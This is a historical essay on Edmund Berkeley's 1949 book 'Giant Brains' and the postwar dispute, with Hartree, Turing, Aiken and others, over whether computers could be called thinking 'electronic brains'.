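# Edmund Berkeley and the postwar debate over calling computers "electronic brains"

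## How computers came to be called brains

Newspapers and magazines of the 1940s and 1950s often called large automatic computers "electronic brains" or "giant brains." In *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book on computers, the American actuary Edmund Berkeley defended the comparison and argued that the machines really think. Several people who built or used computers disagreed, arguing mainly that a computer only carries out instructions people have prepared for it. The two sides differed over what "thinking" means and whether such language misled the public about what computers could do.

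People first used the names for a few machines developed during the Second World War. IBM built the Harvard Mark I based on the ideas of Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist, and the university showed it to the public in August 1944. It was an electromechanical machine, controlled by punched paper tape, whose moving parts took three-tenths of a second to add two 23-digit numbers. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built for the Army between 1943 and 1945, calculated with vacuum tubes. The War Department (1946) told the press that it had close to 18,000 tubes, weighed 30 tons, filled a room 30 feet by 50 and took 1/5000 of a second to do an addition. Bell Telephone Laboratories built its general-purpose calculator from relays, the electrically operated switches used in the telephone network. It could test whether a number produced during a calculation was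 larger or smaller than a set value and choose the next procedure accordingly. All three machines took over work that people had done by hand. In 1946 a "computer" could still be a person, and the Army had employed about 200 of them to complete its artillery firing tables.

Berkeley came to computing from insurance. Born in New York in 1909, he studied mathematics and logic at Harvard and joined Prudential in 1934. *Making Computers Logical* (Sugimoto, 2010) recounts how he tried to apply Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not") to the conditions in insurance contracts there, and how he visited Bell Laboratories in 1941 to see an early relay calculator. He entered active duty with the Naval Reserve in December 1942 and spent ten months of 1945–46 in Aiken's laboratory at Harvard, where he prepared program tapes for the Mark I and helped design its successor. In 1947 he invited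 seven friends to the meeting that founded the Association for Computing Machinery, which became the field's leading professional society. He was its secretary until 1953, according to *Edmund C. Berkeley*, a biographical note from the IEEE Computer Society. He left Prudential in 1948 to set up his own firm, and his book came out in November 1949.

### The word before Berkeley

By then people had been calling calculating devices brains for nearly two decades. When the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, discussed who coined "giant brains", Allan Olley (2009) searched back issues of the *Science News-Letter*, a popular American science weekly. He found "mechanical brain" about three times in the 1930s. The magazine used it in May 1930 for the control system of a planetarium, and in November 1932 for the differential analyzer, a machine for solving differential equations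 that Vannevar Bush had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By November 1944 it was using electronic "brain" for a gunsight that computed where to aim. Harvard's 1944 press release on the Mark I presented the machine as a "super-brain".

*When Technology Became Language* (Nofre, Priestley and Alberts, 2014) connects this vocabulary with the American fascination with robots during the Great Depression, when the world's fairs in Chicago and New York exhibited robots as the embodiment of modern science. Writers of the period also applied "robot" and "brain" to punched-card equipment. The historian of technology Aristotle Tympas traces the habit further back, reporting that every kind of pre-electronic calculating device he has studied had a reputation for intelligence, and that even a slide rule could be "brainy". He infers that the public accepted the computer as a thinking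 machine without much objection because it had heard similar claims for decades. That may well be true of newspaper readers, but it fits specialists less well, since some, including the British physicist Douglas Hartree, were protesting in print by the end of 1946.

Writers began adding "giant" to "brain" a little later, also before the book. On 25 August 1947 the *New York Times* ran a United Press story headlined "New Giant 'Brain' Does Wizard Work". The story described giant "electronic brains" that the National Bureau of Standards was planning, so Olley suspects that the headline just shortened the phrase. In July 1948 the *Atlanta Journal* used "giant brain" for the network analyzer at Georgia Tech, an electrical model on which engineers could work out how a power grid would behave. A power company in India had lost steel transmission lines to rust and wanted to send the same amount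 of electricity over the lines it had left. Tympas quotes the newspaper's explanation that the brain "has thought out similar problems from Florida to Pennsylvania". *The Brain*, a story by Blade (1948) in the October issue of *Amazing Stories*, featured a "gigantic mechanical brain" that filled a whole mountain and came to life.

British reporters wrote the same way about EDSAC, a computer then being built at Cambridge. In October 1947 the *Cambridge Daily News* promised a "brain" that would know the answers to 1,000 questions a minute. A member of the SIGCIS mailing list who signed as Sandra looked through a collection of such cuttings in an EDSAC engineer's papers and never found the phrase "giant brain".

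### Neurons, organs and memory

Reporters got some of this vocabulary from scientists. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the nerve cell as a switch. A neuron in the model either fires or stays silent, and it fires when enough of the neurons that feed into it have just fired. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when it receives both signals, or "or" if one signal is enough. An input that blocks firing supplies "not". A network of these neurons can represent any statement built out of "and", "or" and "not", and so can a circuit of relays or vacuum tubes. A brain and a switching circuit therefore do the same kind of thing, provided that real neurons are as simple as those in the model.

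Two years later the mathematician John von Neumann brought the comparison into engineering. His "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", a plan for ENIAC's successor, was the first description of the layout computers have used ever since, in which the machine fetches numerically coded instructions from a fast internal store. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins*, points out that much of its terminology was biological. Von Neumann called the elementary logic circuits "neurons", the main parts of the machine "organs" and the store its "memory". He nevertheless avoided calling a computer a brain. In lectures he was preparing while dying of cancer, he concluded that living neurons mix digital with analog operation and so are not equivalent to switches. Haigh adds that "memory" was then as jarring a metaphor as "brain". Engineers kept "memory" but dropped "brain", and few people now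 notice that "memory" was a metaphor.

Other computer builders talked in much the same way. George Stibitz, who designed relay calculators at Bell Laboratories, wrote in 1947 of machines that could "understand mathematical language". Nofre and colleagues see such phrases as more than a convenience, because the new machines were replacing human computers, most of them women, and each step of the work could be described in the same terms for either. The crew of the Mark I affectionately called it "Bessy, the Bessel engine", after the Bessel functions it tabulated. Even Aiken, who denied that any computer could think, told a reporter that his next machine would "live" at Harvard, according to *The Thinking Machine*, Time's cover story of January 1950.

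### The ENIAC headlines

Most Americans probably first saw computers compared to brains in February 1946. On the 14th, the Army and the Moore School showed ENIAC to reporters in Philadelphia. Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the project, had it add 5,000 numbers in one second. Then he had it compute the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC finished in 20 seconds, while a person needed about three days. In its press release, the War Department called the machine a "mathematical robot" but cautioned that it could not do creative thinking.

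The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin has made the main study of what newspapers did with this material. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, gathered 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and analysed the headlines. She looked at the nouns that writers used for the machine, the adjectives that described it and the verbs for what it supposedly did. The nouns that kept coming back were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. (She places the press showing on a Saturday, which is a mistake: the War Department marked its release for the morning papers of "Saturday" 16 February.)

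Some headlines were extravagant. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", the *New York Journal-American* had "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", and the *New York Post* began with "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". The *New York Times* ran the more sober "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Pictures also encouraged the comparison with brains. Newspapers printed photographs of people looking small in a room full of wires and lights, and in June *Mechanix Illustrated* laid a picture of ENIAC over one of a human brain.

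Martin gives no totals for her categories, but she lists 36 headlines about ENIAC as examples. Nine call the machine a brain, and none uses "giant brain". Eleven appear under her heading for calculators and computers, though one of those also calls the machine a "Mechanical Einstein". She also files under "brain" a *Baltimore Sun* headline about the "brain child" of a Johns Hopkins man, which is a remark about the inventor. Martin chose these examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how common "brain" was in the American press, but they show that it was one of several popular names in 1946 and was in wide use more than three years before Berkeley's book.

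The collection also comes from a single archive, the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, which holds the cuttings among the court papers of *Sperry Rand v. Honeywell*, the patent suit over ENIAC. They had belonged to John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, and to John Atanasoff, who had built an earlier electronic calculator. Martin assumed that the cuttings were representative. She also assumed that she could study the headlines without the articles, citing research on how many readers only skim. But the articles were often more careful than their headlines. The *Journal-American* story under the "Robot Brain" headline reported the War Department's warning that ENIAC does not replace creative human thinking. The cuttings cannot establish her larger thesis that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, so she has to use opinion surveys from 1963 and later.

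### What the book added

Berkeley acknowledged in the preface that the machines "are called sometimes mechanical brains", and he thought the name natural for something so much like a brain made of hardware and wire. He introduced "giant" more as a proposal, writing that since their powers are like those of a giant, "we may call them giant ...". He may well have believed that he was coining the term.

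On the SIGCIS list, James Cortada, a historian of computing at IBM, was inclined to credit the phrase "giant brains" to Berkeley or his editor. He recalled that John Diebold had picked up the word "automation" from Ford, when hardly anyone outside the company had heard it, and made it famous by putting it in a book title. Bernadette Longo, who later wrote the biography *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals* (2015), remembered "numerous" uses of "giant brains" in the *Science News-Letter* of the 1930s. Olley's search does not support her recollection. It found "mechanical brain" in that magazine, but no machine called a "giant brain" before 1950 in any journal in the JSTOR database. Newspapers did use the phrase in 1947 and 1948, however, so Berkeley did not coin it. Olley guessed that several writers came up with it separately because the machines were so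 big, which is the simplest explanation. He and Cortada agree that Berkeley popularized it.

How far he did so is hard to measure. The book sold over 15,000 copies between November 1949 and 1958, and a paperback sold over 6,800 more between 1960 and 1967, according to figures that Sugimoto found in Berkeley's papers. Those are good sales for a book with chapters on relay circuits and an appendix on mathematics, but a big-city newspaper reached more readers in one morning. Computers had already made headlines in 1946, so History of Information's *Edmund Berkeley Publishes "Giant Brains," the First Popular Book on Electronic Computers* is wrong to place the book years before the public heard much about them. According to the same account, the publisher, Wiley, already had a surprise success with *Cybernetics* (1948), in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the control of machines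 with that of animals. Readers were therefore already interested in the subject when Berkeley's book came out.

Specialists soon reviewed Berkeley's book. In *Physics Today*, the physicist S. P. Frankel found its accounts of the machines "for the most part lucid and accurate", but thought Berkeley "only feebly" defended the claim that they think. Frankel called Berkeley's social outlook "amiable but entirely unoriginal". Hartree also reviewed the book, for the *British Journal of Applied Physics*.

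The mass magazines of the following months show little sign of the influence of *Giant Brains*. In January 1950, Time wrote of "superhuman brains" and "brainy monsters", and counted Wiener's *Cybernetics* among the first signs of the excitement over the machines. On 18 February, the Saturday Evening Post published John Kobler's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950). Kobler reported that observers often called the machines "mechanical brains", and he contrasted Wiener, who saw a close likeness between computer and brain, with Aiken, whom the name infuriated. He also quoted Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories on mechanized thinking. He did not mention Berkeley or his book, or use the phrase "giant brains", although the article was a natural place to do so. Two articles from the first three months are a small sample, but they suggest that journalists could write about thinking machines without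 drawing on the book.

*Behind the Giant Brains* (Leary, 1957), which introduced computers to the readers of *Radio & Television News*, called "giant brains" Berkeley's "much abused term". So by 1957 at least one trade journalist attributed the phrase to Berkeley and thought it overused. Berkeley had meanwhile kept the word "brain" in use through his business. In October 1950 *Radio-Electronics* put his small relay computer, Simon, on its cover as the "World's Smallest Electronic Brain". He went on to sell construction kits to schoolboys and hobbyists, including the Brainiac of 1957, named from "Brain-Imitating Almost-Automatic Computer". *Conjoined Twins* (Haigh) reports that Herbert Simon, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, first learned about computers from Berkeley's *Giant Brains* and then built a mail-order kit advertised as a "genuine brain machine".

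The IEEE Computer Society's biographical note credits Berkeley's book with having "fastened the 'brain' name on computers". That credit is fair for the phrase "giant brains" but too generous for the word "brain", which headline writers had applied to computers in 1946, and scientists and publicity offices before them. In the 2009 exchange, Haigh thought the book had also popularized a more important phrase, Berkeley's definition of the computer as a machine that "handles information". As far as Haigh knew, no earlier work had given general readers so broad a picture of the computer. He thought Berkeley found the comparison with a brain reasonable because computers handle information.

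## Berkeley's case that machines think

Berkeley's argument that computers think also rested on his idea that they handle information. Berkeley set it out in his first chapter, "Can Machines Think?", in five steps:

1. Nobody knows how the human brain thinks.
2. People therefore have to define thinking by describing the behaviour they call thinking.
3. Adding 12 and 8, choosing a road at a signpost and finding an address on a map are all thinking.
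4. Machines can do the same kinds of thing.
5. Machines can therefore think.

His first step was to summarize what physiologists knew. He wrote that the brain has about 10 billion nerve cells, but that nobody knew how they were connected or could watch a living brain work in detail without hurting or killing the person. Scientists could say a little about nerves and chemical changes but could not explain how a person adds 2 and 3.

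Berkeley then matched each human example with a machine. An ordinary adding machine adds two ten-digit numbers much faster than a person. He compared the Bell Laboratories calculator, which selects its next procedure according to the size of a number, to a traveller reading a signpost and turning left or right. For the example of reading a map, he imagined someone looking for 305 Main Street in Kalamazoo. The Bell machine could store the map as a long list of city blocks, with the streets and house numbers in each, and search for the right block. This last case was only a suggestion, but to Berkeley it showed the basic operation of all thinking, which is called learning and remembering in people and storing and referring to information in machines.

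He also wrote that if a dog or a horse could add numbers and tell the answers, people would certainly say that it could think. This implies that they should say the same of a machine that can do so.

### Thinking and mechanical brains

Berkeley opens the second chapter by defining thinking as "computing, reasoning, and other handling of information". He describes information as a collection of ideas or, physically, a collection of marks that have meaning. Handling it means proceeding logically from some ideas to others or, physically, changing some marks into other marks in ways that have meaning. A year later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing declined to define "think" and instead replaced the question "Can machines think?" with another.

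The physical half of the definition let Berkeley treat brains and machines alike. He drew up a table of 25 kinds of equipment for handling information and rated each for cost, compactness, permanence, ease of erasing and versatility. He listed nerve cells first and rated them highly for compactness and versatility, but did not think them cheap. The other kinds include pebbles, knotted string, printed books, relays and vacuum tubes. He wrote that the equipment affects how much effort the work takes, but that the laws of correct reasoning do not depend on it. If thinking is changing marks correctly, it should not matter what the marks are made of. This amounts to a second argument for thinking machines, and it is better than the first because it does not rely on ignorance about the brain.

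For Berkeley, a mechanical brain had to do more than think in this sense. He defined it as a machine that handles information, transfers it automatically from one part to another and has flexible control over the sequence of its operations. People write the whole program beforehand, put it in and press "start", and nobody has to carry numbers between parts or give instructions from minute to minute. Berkeley said that machines that handle information were more than 2,000 years old, but that the other two properties were new.

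### How Simon adds 1 and 2

To show how such a machine works, Berkeley designed the simplest one he could and named it Simon, after Simple Simon of the nursery rhyme. He had presented the idea to the Association for Symbolic Logic in 1947, according to the Online Archive of California's *Edmund C. Berkeley papers*.

Simon works with only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, which it represents in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. It holds them in registers, each made of two relays that stand for 1 when on and 0 when off. There are 15 registers: one for input (I), eight for storage (S1 to S8), five for computing (C1 to C5) and one for output (O). C1, C2 and C3 take in numbers, C4 takes in the code for an operation, and C5 holds the result. The four operations are addition (00), negation (01), finding whether one number is greater than another (10) and selecting one of two numbers (11).

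Simon reads two punched paper tapes. The input tape carries the problem, which for "add 1 and 2" is three lines: 00 for "add", 01 for 1 and 10 for 2. The program tape directs each item to its place. Every instruction on it consists of two register codes, with the receiving register first and the sending register second, because the receiver has to be ready before anything arrives. The whole program is four transfers:

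| Transfer | Code on the program tape | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| I to C4 | 1101, 0001 | 00, the operation "add" |
| I to C1 | 1010, 0001 | 01, the number 1 |
| I to C2 | 1011, 0001 | 10, the number 2 |
| C5 to O | 1111, 1110 | 11, the result |

Simon's wiring performs the addition, so no instruction has to specify how to add. After the third transfer, the positions of the relays in C1, C2 and C4 let current reach both relays of C5, so C5 holds 11. Berkeley suggested that readers check this by marking the closed contacts on his circuit diagram with a coloured pencil and tracing the current. The fourth transfer copies 11 into the output register, and both output lights come on to show 3.

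In the negation circuit, the right-hand relay of C5 copies that of C1, and the left-hand relay of C5 comes on only when the two relays of C1 differ. An input of 01, or 1, therefore gives 11, or 3. That is the correct negative in Simon's arithmetic, where 1 plus 3 is 0, just as one quarter turn followed by three more leaves a person facing the original direction.

Simon was only a design when the book came out. A technician, William Porter, and two Columbia graduate students, Robert Jensen and Andrew Vall, had a working version ready by April 1950. It cost about $600, according to the fact sheet reproduced in Columbia University's *Simon*. The finished machine weighed 39 pounds, had 16 registers and took about two-thirds of a second per operation. Its first problem used all four operations. Simon had to add 2 and 1, find the negative of 3, then select 2 if the first result was greater than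 the second and 3 if not. The results were 3 and 1, so the answer was 2.

In *Simple Simon*, an article for *Scientific American*, Berkeley (1950) conceded that the process "may seem so simple as to lack meaning", but argued that the machine still has to remember results from earlier stages, refer back to them and combine them. This fairly describes what the relays do, if "remember" means only what he defined it to mean.

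### Ears, winking eyes and a "mentality of 4"

Berkeley described Simon's parts in bodily terms. The two tape readers are its ears, the left one for the problem and the right one for the program. The lights are eyes, and Simon "tells his answer by winking". The relays and wires are "flesh and nerves". Berkeley also wrote that Simon has a "mentality of 4", meaning that it has four numbers and four operations. He warned readers that he did not mean a mental age of four.

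Within a year, Berkeley had gone from counting the numbers a machine could represent to comparing a machine with a child. In *World's Smallest Electric Brain*, Berkeley and Jensen (1950) wrote that Simon compared with a child of two "in number mentality", and also called it a "little idiot". They described a machine that follows orders prepared in advance as a dictatorship, and one whose results feed back into its control as a democracy.

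Berkeley defended this way of writing in the book's preface. "Of course, the machines are not living," he wrote, but he argued that treating things as persons makes any subject vivid and easier to understand. He noted that songwriters and cartoonists do it all the time, and that people call a ship or a locomotive "she" and speak of "Old Man River" and "Father Time".

This defends a figure of speech but does not show that machines think. Someone who calls a ship "she" does not believe the ship is female, but Berkeley did believe that machines think, and he gave a definition and examples to prove it. A reader could accept or reject that argument whether they found the winking eyes harmless fun or silly.

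Berkeley did not always distinguish figurative from literal language. In the preface, he gives "memory" as an example of figurative language, used in place of "capacity to store information". But in the first chapter, remembering is the basic operation that brains and machines share, and his argument depends on that being literally true. "Ears" and "eyes" are plainly figures of speech, but a reader cannot tell whether "memory", "learn" or "know" is meant literally.

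Montfort (2007), in *You Can and Must Understand Giant Brains Now!*, admits he picked up Berkeley's book hoping to be amused by its unironic talk of "giant brains". But he found it clearly written, and he judged its account of Simon detailed enough for a reader to understand the essentials of electronic computing.

### What the machines could not yet do

Berkeley listed twelve things that machines could do, but he did not claim that they could do every kind of thinking. He said they could learn what people told them, apply instructions when needed, read and remember numbers, do arithmetic, look up values in tables, and make a choice after looking at a result. They could also carry out long chains of these operations, write out an answer, make sure it was right, know when one problem was finished and turn to another, determine most of their own instructions, and work unattended.

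Berkeley then listed four things that no machine so far built could do:

- think intuitively
- make bright guesses and leap to conclusions
- determine all its own instructions
- perceive complex situations outside itself and interpret them.

Berkeley remarked that a fox can do all four. He saw good reason to believe machines would eventually do "most, if not all" of them, because people had only just begun to build mechanical brains. He described those already finished, all built since 1940, as "children".

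Instructions appear in both lists because machines could determine most of their own instructions, but not all. Berkeley reported that people were already working out methods for a machine to determine more than 99 per cent of its routine orders. Lovelace's objection that a computer originates nothing applies to the instructions a machine could not determine for itself.

The fourth limit weakens one of Berkeley's own examples. A traveller at a fork has to notice the signpost, read it and connect it with the roads ahead before choosing. The Bell calculator only compares two numbers already inside it. It therefore matches only the traveller's final choice, and the earlier steps are among the things Berkeley said no machine could do.

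### Do adding machines and telephones think?

Berkeley defined thinking by behaviour because nobody knew how the brain thinks. That ignorance is a good reason to go by behaviour for the time being, but it does not show that behaviour is all there is to thinking. Berkeley himself wrote only that we cannot "yet" tell what thinking is by observing the brain. A later discovery that people and machines add in quite different ways would probably not have troubled him. He already knew that the brain has no little wheels that turn three steps on from 2 to reach 5, as a desk calculator might, and he still counted both as thinking.

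Berkeley's example of an adding horse is more awkward than he let on. A German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was responding to small, unintended movements by the questioner. Once people knew this, they stopped believing that Hans could add, even though his answers had been right. But it was a test of behaviour that exposed Hans, who failed when the questioner did not know the answer. An adding machine would pass that test. The case therefore shows that a few correct answers are not enough, which is a problem for Berkeley's brief examples more than for the idea of judging by behaviour.

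By those examples, an ordinary adding machine thinks. Berkeley accepted this, since an adding machine was the first machine he offered as proof. But it is not a mechanical brain, because a person has to enter each new pair of numbers and decide what to do with the result. Right after the argument, Berkeley used "a machine that thinks" and "a mechanical brain" as two names for the same thing, which would exclude the adding machine from the machines that think. If handling information is enough for thinking, then thinking machines were not new by 1949, and ENIAC's novelty was its ability to carry out a long series of steps without help.

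The dial telephone is a harder case for Berkeley's definition of thinking as handling information. He included it among the machines that perform chains of operations with information, since it selects one of 7 million telephones by sorting on each letter and digit in turn. By his definition, a dial telephone therefore thinks. He never drew that conclusion, and he did not count the telephone as a mechanical brain, presumably because it goes through the same routine for every call. Most people would say a definition of thinking that includes the telephone is too broad.

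Berkeley did not discuss this problem, but he could have replied, based on his book, that thinking comes in kinds and degrees. He treats thinking as many separate skills, listing twelve, and his "mentality" measures how many different ideas a machine can express. In the preface he claims only that the new machines come "closer to being a brain that thinks" than any before 1940. On this view, the telephone has one small skill out of a long list, a giant brain has a dozen, and a person has many more. The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim that machines think much less exciting. Nobody had denied that telephone exchanges could connect calls, so the only remaining dispute would be whether to call that thinking.

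Berkeley's definition requires marks that have meaning, and in his examples people seem to supply that meaning. In the book, Simon's four numbers can stand for east, north, west and south, in that order, so 10 means west. In the *Scientific American* article, the order is north, east, south and west, so 10 means south. The relays are the same in both cases, and only the person reading the lights knows which direction 10 stands for.

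The best answer Berkeley could give, again a reconstruction, is that some marks have a meaning for the machine because of what they make it do. Simon adds when 00 arrives in C4, but the same 00 is the number zero when it arrives in C1. This difference is in the wiring, and nobody has to interpret it. A defender could add that nerve impulses presumably get their meaning in a similar way. This answer works fairly well for Simon's instructions but not for its data, because nothing Simon does depends on whether 10 means west, south or two apples. A machine that used the number to steer itself would be a better candidate, but it would have to perceive its surroundings, which Berkeley listed among the things machines could not yet do.

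A year later, Berkeley and Jensen avoided the question by defining information without reference to meaning. They wrote that for an electric brain, information is "simply the arrangement of certain physical equipment". This definition is easier to apply, but it makes the definition of thinking even broader, so that it more clearly includes the telephone.

### His later statements

Berkeley put his position more strongly in 1950. In their article, he and Jensen wrote that the digital machine of the future seemed to have "an unlimited capacity to think". In *Scientific American*, Berkeley wrote that machines that handle information had "the spark of automatic activity", which he explained as the capacity to pay attention and respond to a series of stimuli. In "Machine 'Intelligence'", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in January 1952, he credited military deciphering machines with a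 "wonderful facility" for problems about the meaning of words, but added that he knew very little about them because he did not want access to classified information. In February 1964 he published an editorial, "Computers and Thought", in his magazine, *Computers and Automation*.

The biographical note *Edmund C. Berkeley* says that he "never recanted" and insisted all his life that his first book was right. An editorial he wrote at 76 supports this. In the May–June 1985 issue of his magazine, by then renamed *Computers and People*, he answered a friend who hoped that Berkeley would never succeed in substituting artificial intelligence for real intelligence. He repeated his 1949 argument with "intelligent" in place of "thinking", including the sum of 12 and 8, the signpost, the comparison of memory with storage, and the dog or horse that could add. He still argued for judging by behaviour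 because nobody could yet take a brain apart and see how it handles information.

Berkeley added a list of ten dictionary definitions of intelligence, including the ability to learn from experience and to deal with new situations. He claimed that a suitably programmed computer could have all of these abilities. As evidence, he said that programs were world champions at checkers and backgammon and that the best chess programs beat 95 per cent of club players. He was wrong about checkers, since a human player, Marion Tinsley, held the title at the time. Even if he had been right, skill at three board games would be weak evidence that computers could deal with new situations, because the rules of a game fix in advance what can happen.

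Berkeley concluded that machines were already more intelligent than "great numbers of human beings". But he also wrote that people have great capacities of intelligence that machines lack and "may not have for centuries". In 1949 he had promised "much more remarkable giant brains" soon, without saying when machines would acquire the four missing abilities. He had since become more cautious about how long that would take, but he was no less sure that machines think.

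The same issue of Computers and People carried "Towards Machines That Think", an article by the Indian journalist N. N. Sachitanand. He described expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and remarked that the computer manipulates symbols that it "recognizes but does not understand". Berkeley's editorial did not answer the old question of whether a machine can understand what its symbols mean.

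## The objection that computers only do what they are told

People who built and used computers had been objecting to talk of thinking machines for more than three years when Berkeley's book came out. In February 1946 the War Department warned reporters that ENIAC could not think creatively, and John Mauchly, its co-inventor, said that it did not replace original human thinking. In October he wrote to a pupil that the machine knew arithmetic but not algebra. Presumably he meant that it could do the sums but people had to work out which sums would solve the problem. A few newspapers passed the warning on. Martin quotes the *Washington News* of April 1946, which called the machines "super-brains" but said they were "unable to do any actual thinking".

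### "A misleading term"

The name "electronic brain" caused a public argument in Britain that autumn. On 31 October 1946 Admiral Lord Mountbatten, president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers, told its members that an "electronic brain" would soon do work like that of the "semi-automatic portion of the human brain". He said that engineers were designing machines to exercise "those hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgment", and that one of these machines could even play "a rather mediocre game of chess". *An "Electronic Brain"*, in the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1946), reported that he also foresaw a memory machine the size of a large desk that would give readers any information they needed when they pressed a few keys.

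The next day *The Times* ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain: Solving Abstruse Problems; Valves with a Memory". Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, treats it as a report of Mountbatten's speech, which had mentioned an electronic brain and memory. This is much more likely than Martin's explanation, that it resulted from an article on ENIAC in *Nature* by Douglas Hartree, who had used the machine on a visit to America. Hartree's article was almost three weeks old and called ENIAC "An Electronic Calculating Machine". But Gonçalves is wrong to say that Mountbatten introduced the term "electronic brain", because a Philadelphia newspaper had used it for ENIAC in February.

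*The Times* printed Hartree's letter of complaint on 7 November under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". He mainly argued that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators (quoted in Gonçalves 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*).

He had to persuade government scientists as well as headline writers. On 6 November the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research had announced the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory, in a press release that called it "a New Automatic Brain". Three days later the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, said on the radio that the ACE would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. Darwin then wrote to *The Times* that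 Mountbatten had been fully informed about the ACE and had described its capacities correctly.

Hartree gave his reasons at more length in a BBC talk that December, which Jones (2016) describes in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*. A computer could test whether one number was bigger than another and proceed accordingly, and Hartree thought it "not unfair" to call this "a limited amount of judgement". Berkeley later compared the same ability to a traveller's choice at a signpost. Hartree still rejected "electronic brain", because the programmer had to decide in advance what the machine would do in each case.

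Historians disagree about who made one remark from that November. On the day Hartree's letter appeared, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article based on interviews with Hartree, Turing and John Womersley at the National Physical Laboratory, including the comment that the recent fashion "to decry human reason is a path which leads straight to Nazism". Martin attributes this to Turing, but Gonçalves attributes it to Hartree and, in the abstract of another article, *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, contrasts it with Turing's wish to give machines "fair play". The speaker was almost certainly Hartree. In the *Telegraph* article, he rejected the idea that the ACE could completely replace the human brain, while Turing predicted that in perhaps 30 years people would be able to question the machine as easily as they question one another.

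None of these people could have been answering Berkeley, whose book came out three years later. Objections to the book itself are harder to find, though Frankel complained in *Physics Today* that Berkeley defended his claim "only feebly". Three months after the book came out, Howard Aiken, in whose laboratory Berkeley had worked, told *The Saturday Evening Post* that computers "can't think any more than a stone", but he was attacking the name "mechanical brains" in general, not the book. The fullest arguments came from Britain, where Turing and his critics replied to one another. Berkeley took no part, but their arguments also apply to his claim.

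### Can a machine originate anything?

In his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949), Hartree wrote that "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the designer and the operator. He supported this by quoting Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree left open what later machines could do, and called it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether anyone could build equipment that would learn and "think for itself".

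In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing read Lovelace as saying that she had no evidence Babbage's Analytical Engine could learn, which does not mean that it could not. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other machine that moves step by step between a fixed set of states. If any machine of that kind can learn, the Engine could have learned too.

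Turing also suggested how to make a computer learn. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to program a machine that could hold a conversation. He thought it would be quicker to write a simpler program that simulated a child's mind and then teach it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. Teachers would also give it instructions in a symbolic language, because rewards and punishments alone convey very little information. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

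This proposal seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do and so cannot change. Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He drew a comparison with the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while laws change. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was happening inside it. The machine would then behave in ways that people had not known how to order.

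A critic could still say that any originality belongs to whoever wrote the learning program. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Nobody credits a schoolteacher with everything a pupil later discovers. Turing's question is his best reply, because the critic must then explain what a taught person does that a taught machine could not. His argument from surprise is weaker. He reported that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. But things that originate nothing, such as a falling roof tile, can also surprise people.

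In May and June 1951, five of the people behind Britain's computers gave talks on the BBC's Third Programme, a station for serious music and ideas. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) shows that the first three speakers each took a different view of Lovelace's remark.

Hartree, who spoke first, accepted the objection. He explained that a computer could alter its own instructions during a calculation, but that the programmer had thought out all the alterations and the machine carried them out "literally and blindly and without thinking". He admitted that playing chess would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking, but said that Lovelace's words would still apply. He slightly misquoted her by adding the word "only", which made her seem to rule out anything people did not know how to order a machine to do. Turing had pointed out the year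 before that the word is not in her text.

Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project, sided partly with Hartree. He warned listeners not to picture a machine reading an instruction and faithfully choosing what to do. He said it obeys instructions as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if set the other. But he added that even a fairly short program could lead to operations too complex for its author to predict, so Lovelace's remark "needs to be received with some reserve".

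A week later Turing gave his own view in *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He agreed that a computer does only what people order it to do, but said they need not know what the consequences of their orders will be, just as someone who plants a seed gets a plant without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". Requiring the result to be interesting excludes accidents and mistakes, which his argument from surprise in 1950 had not done.

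Turing also defended the name "brain". He argued that if real brains are machines whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate, a computer with enough storage and the right program could behave like a brain. He guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. But he agreed that Lovelace's remark described very well how people used computers in 1951, and he thought the wisest criticism of "electronic brains" was that nobody yet knew how to program them to behave like brains. He and Hartree therefore disagreed more about what people might one day do with computers than about existing machines.

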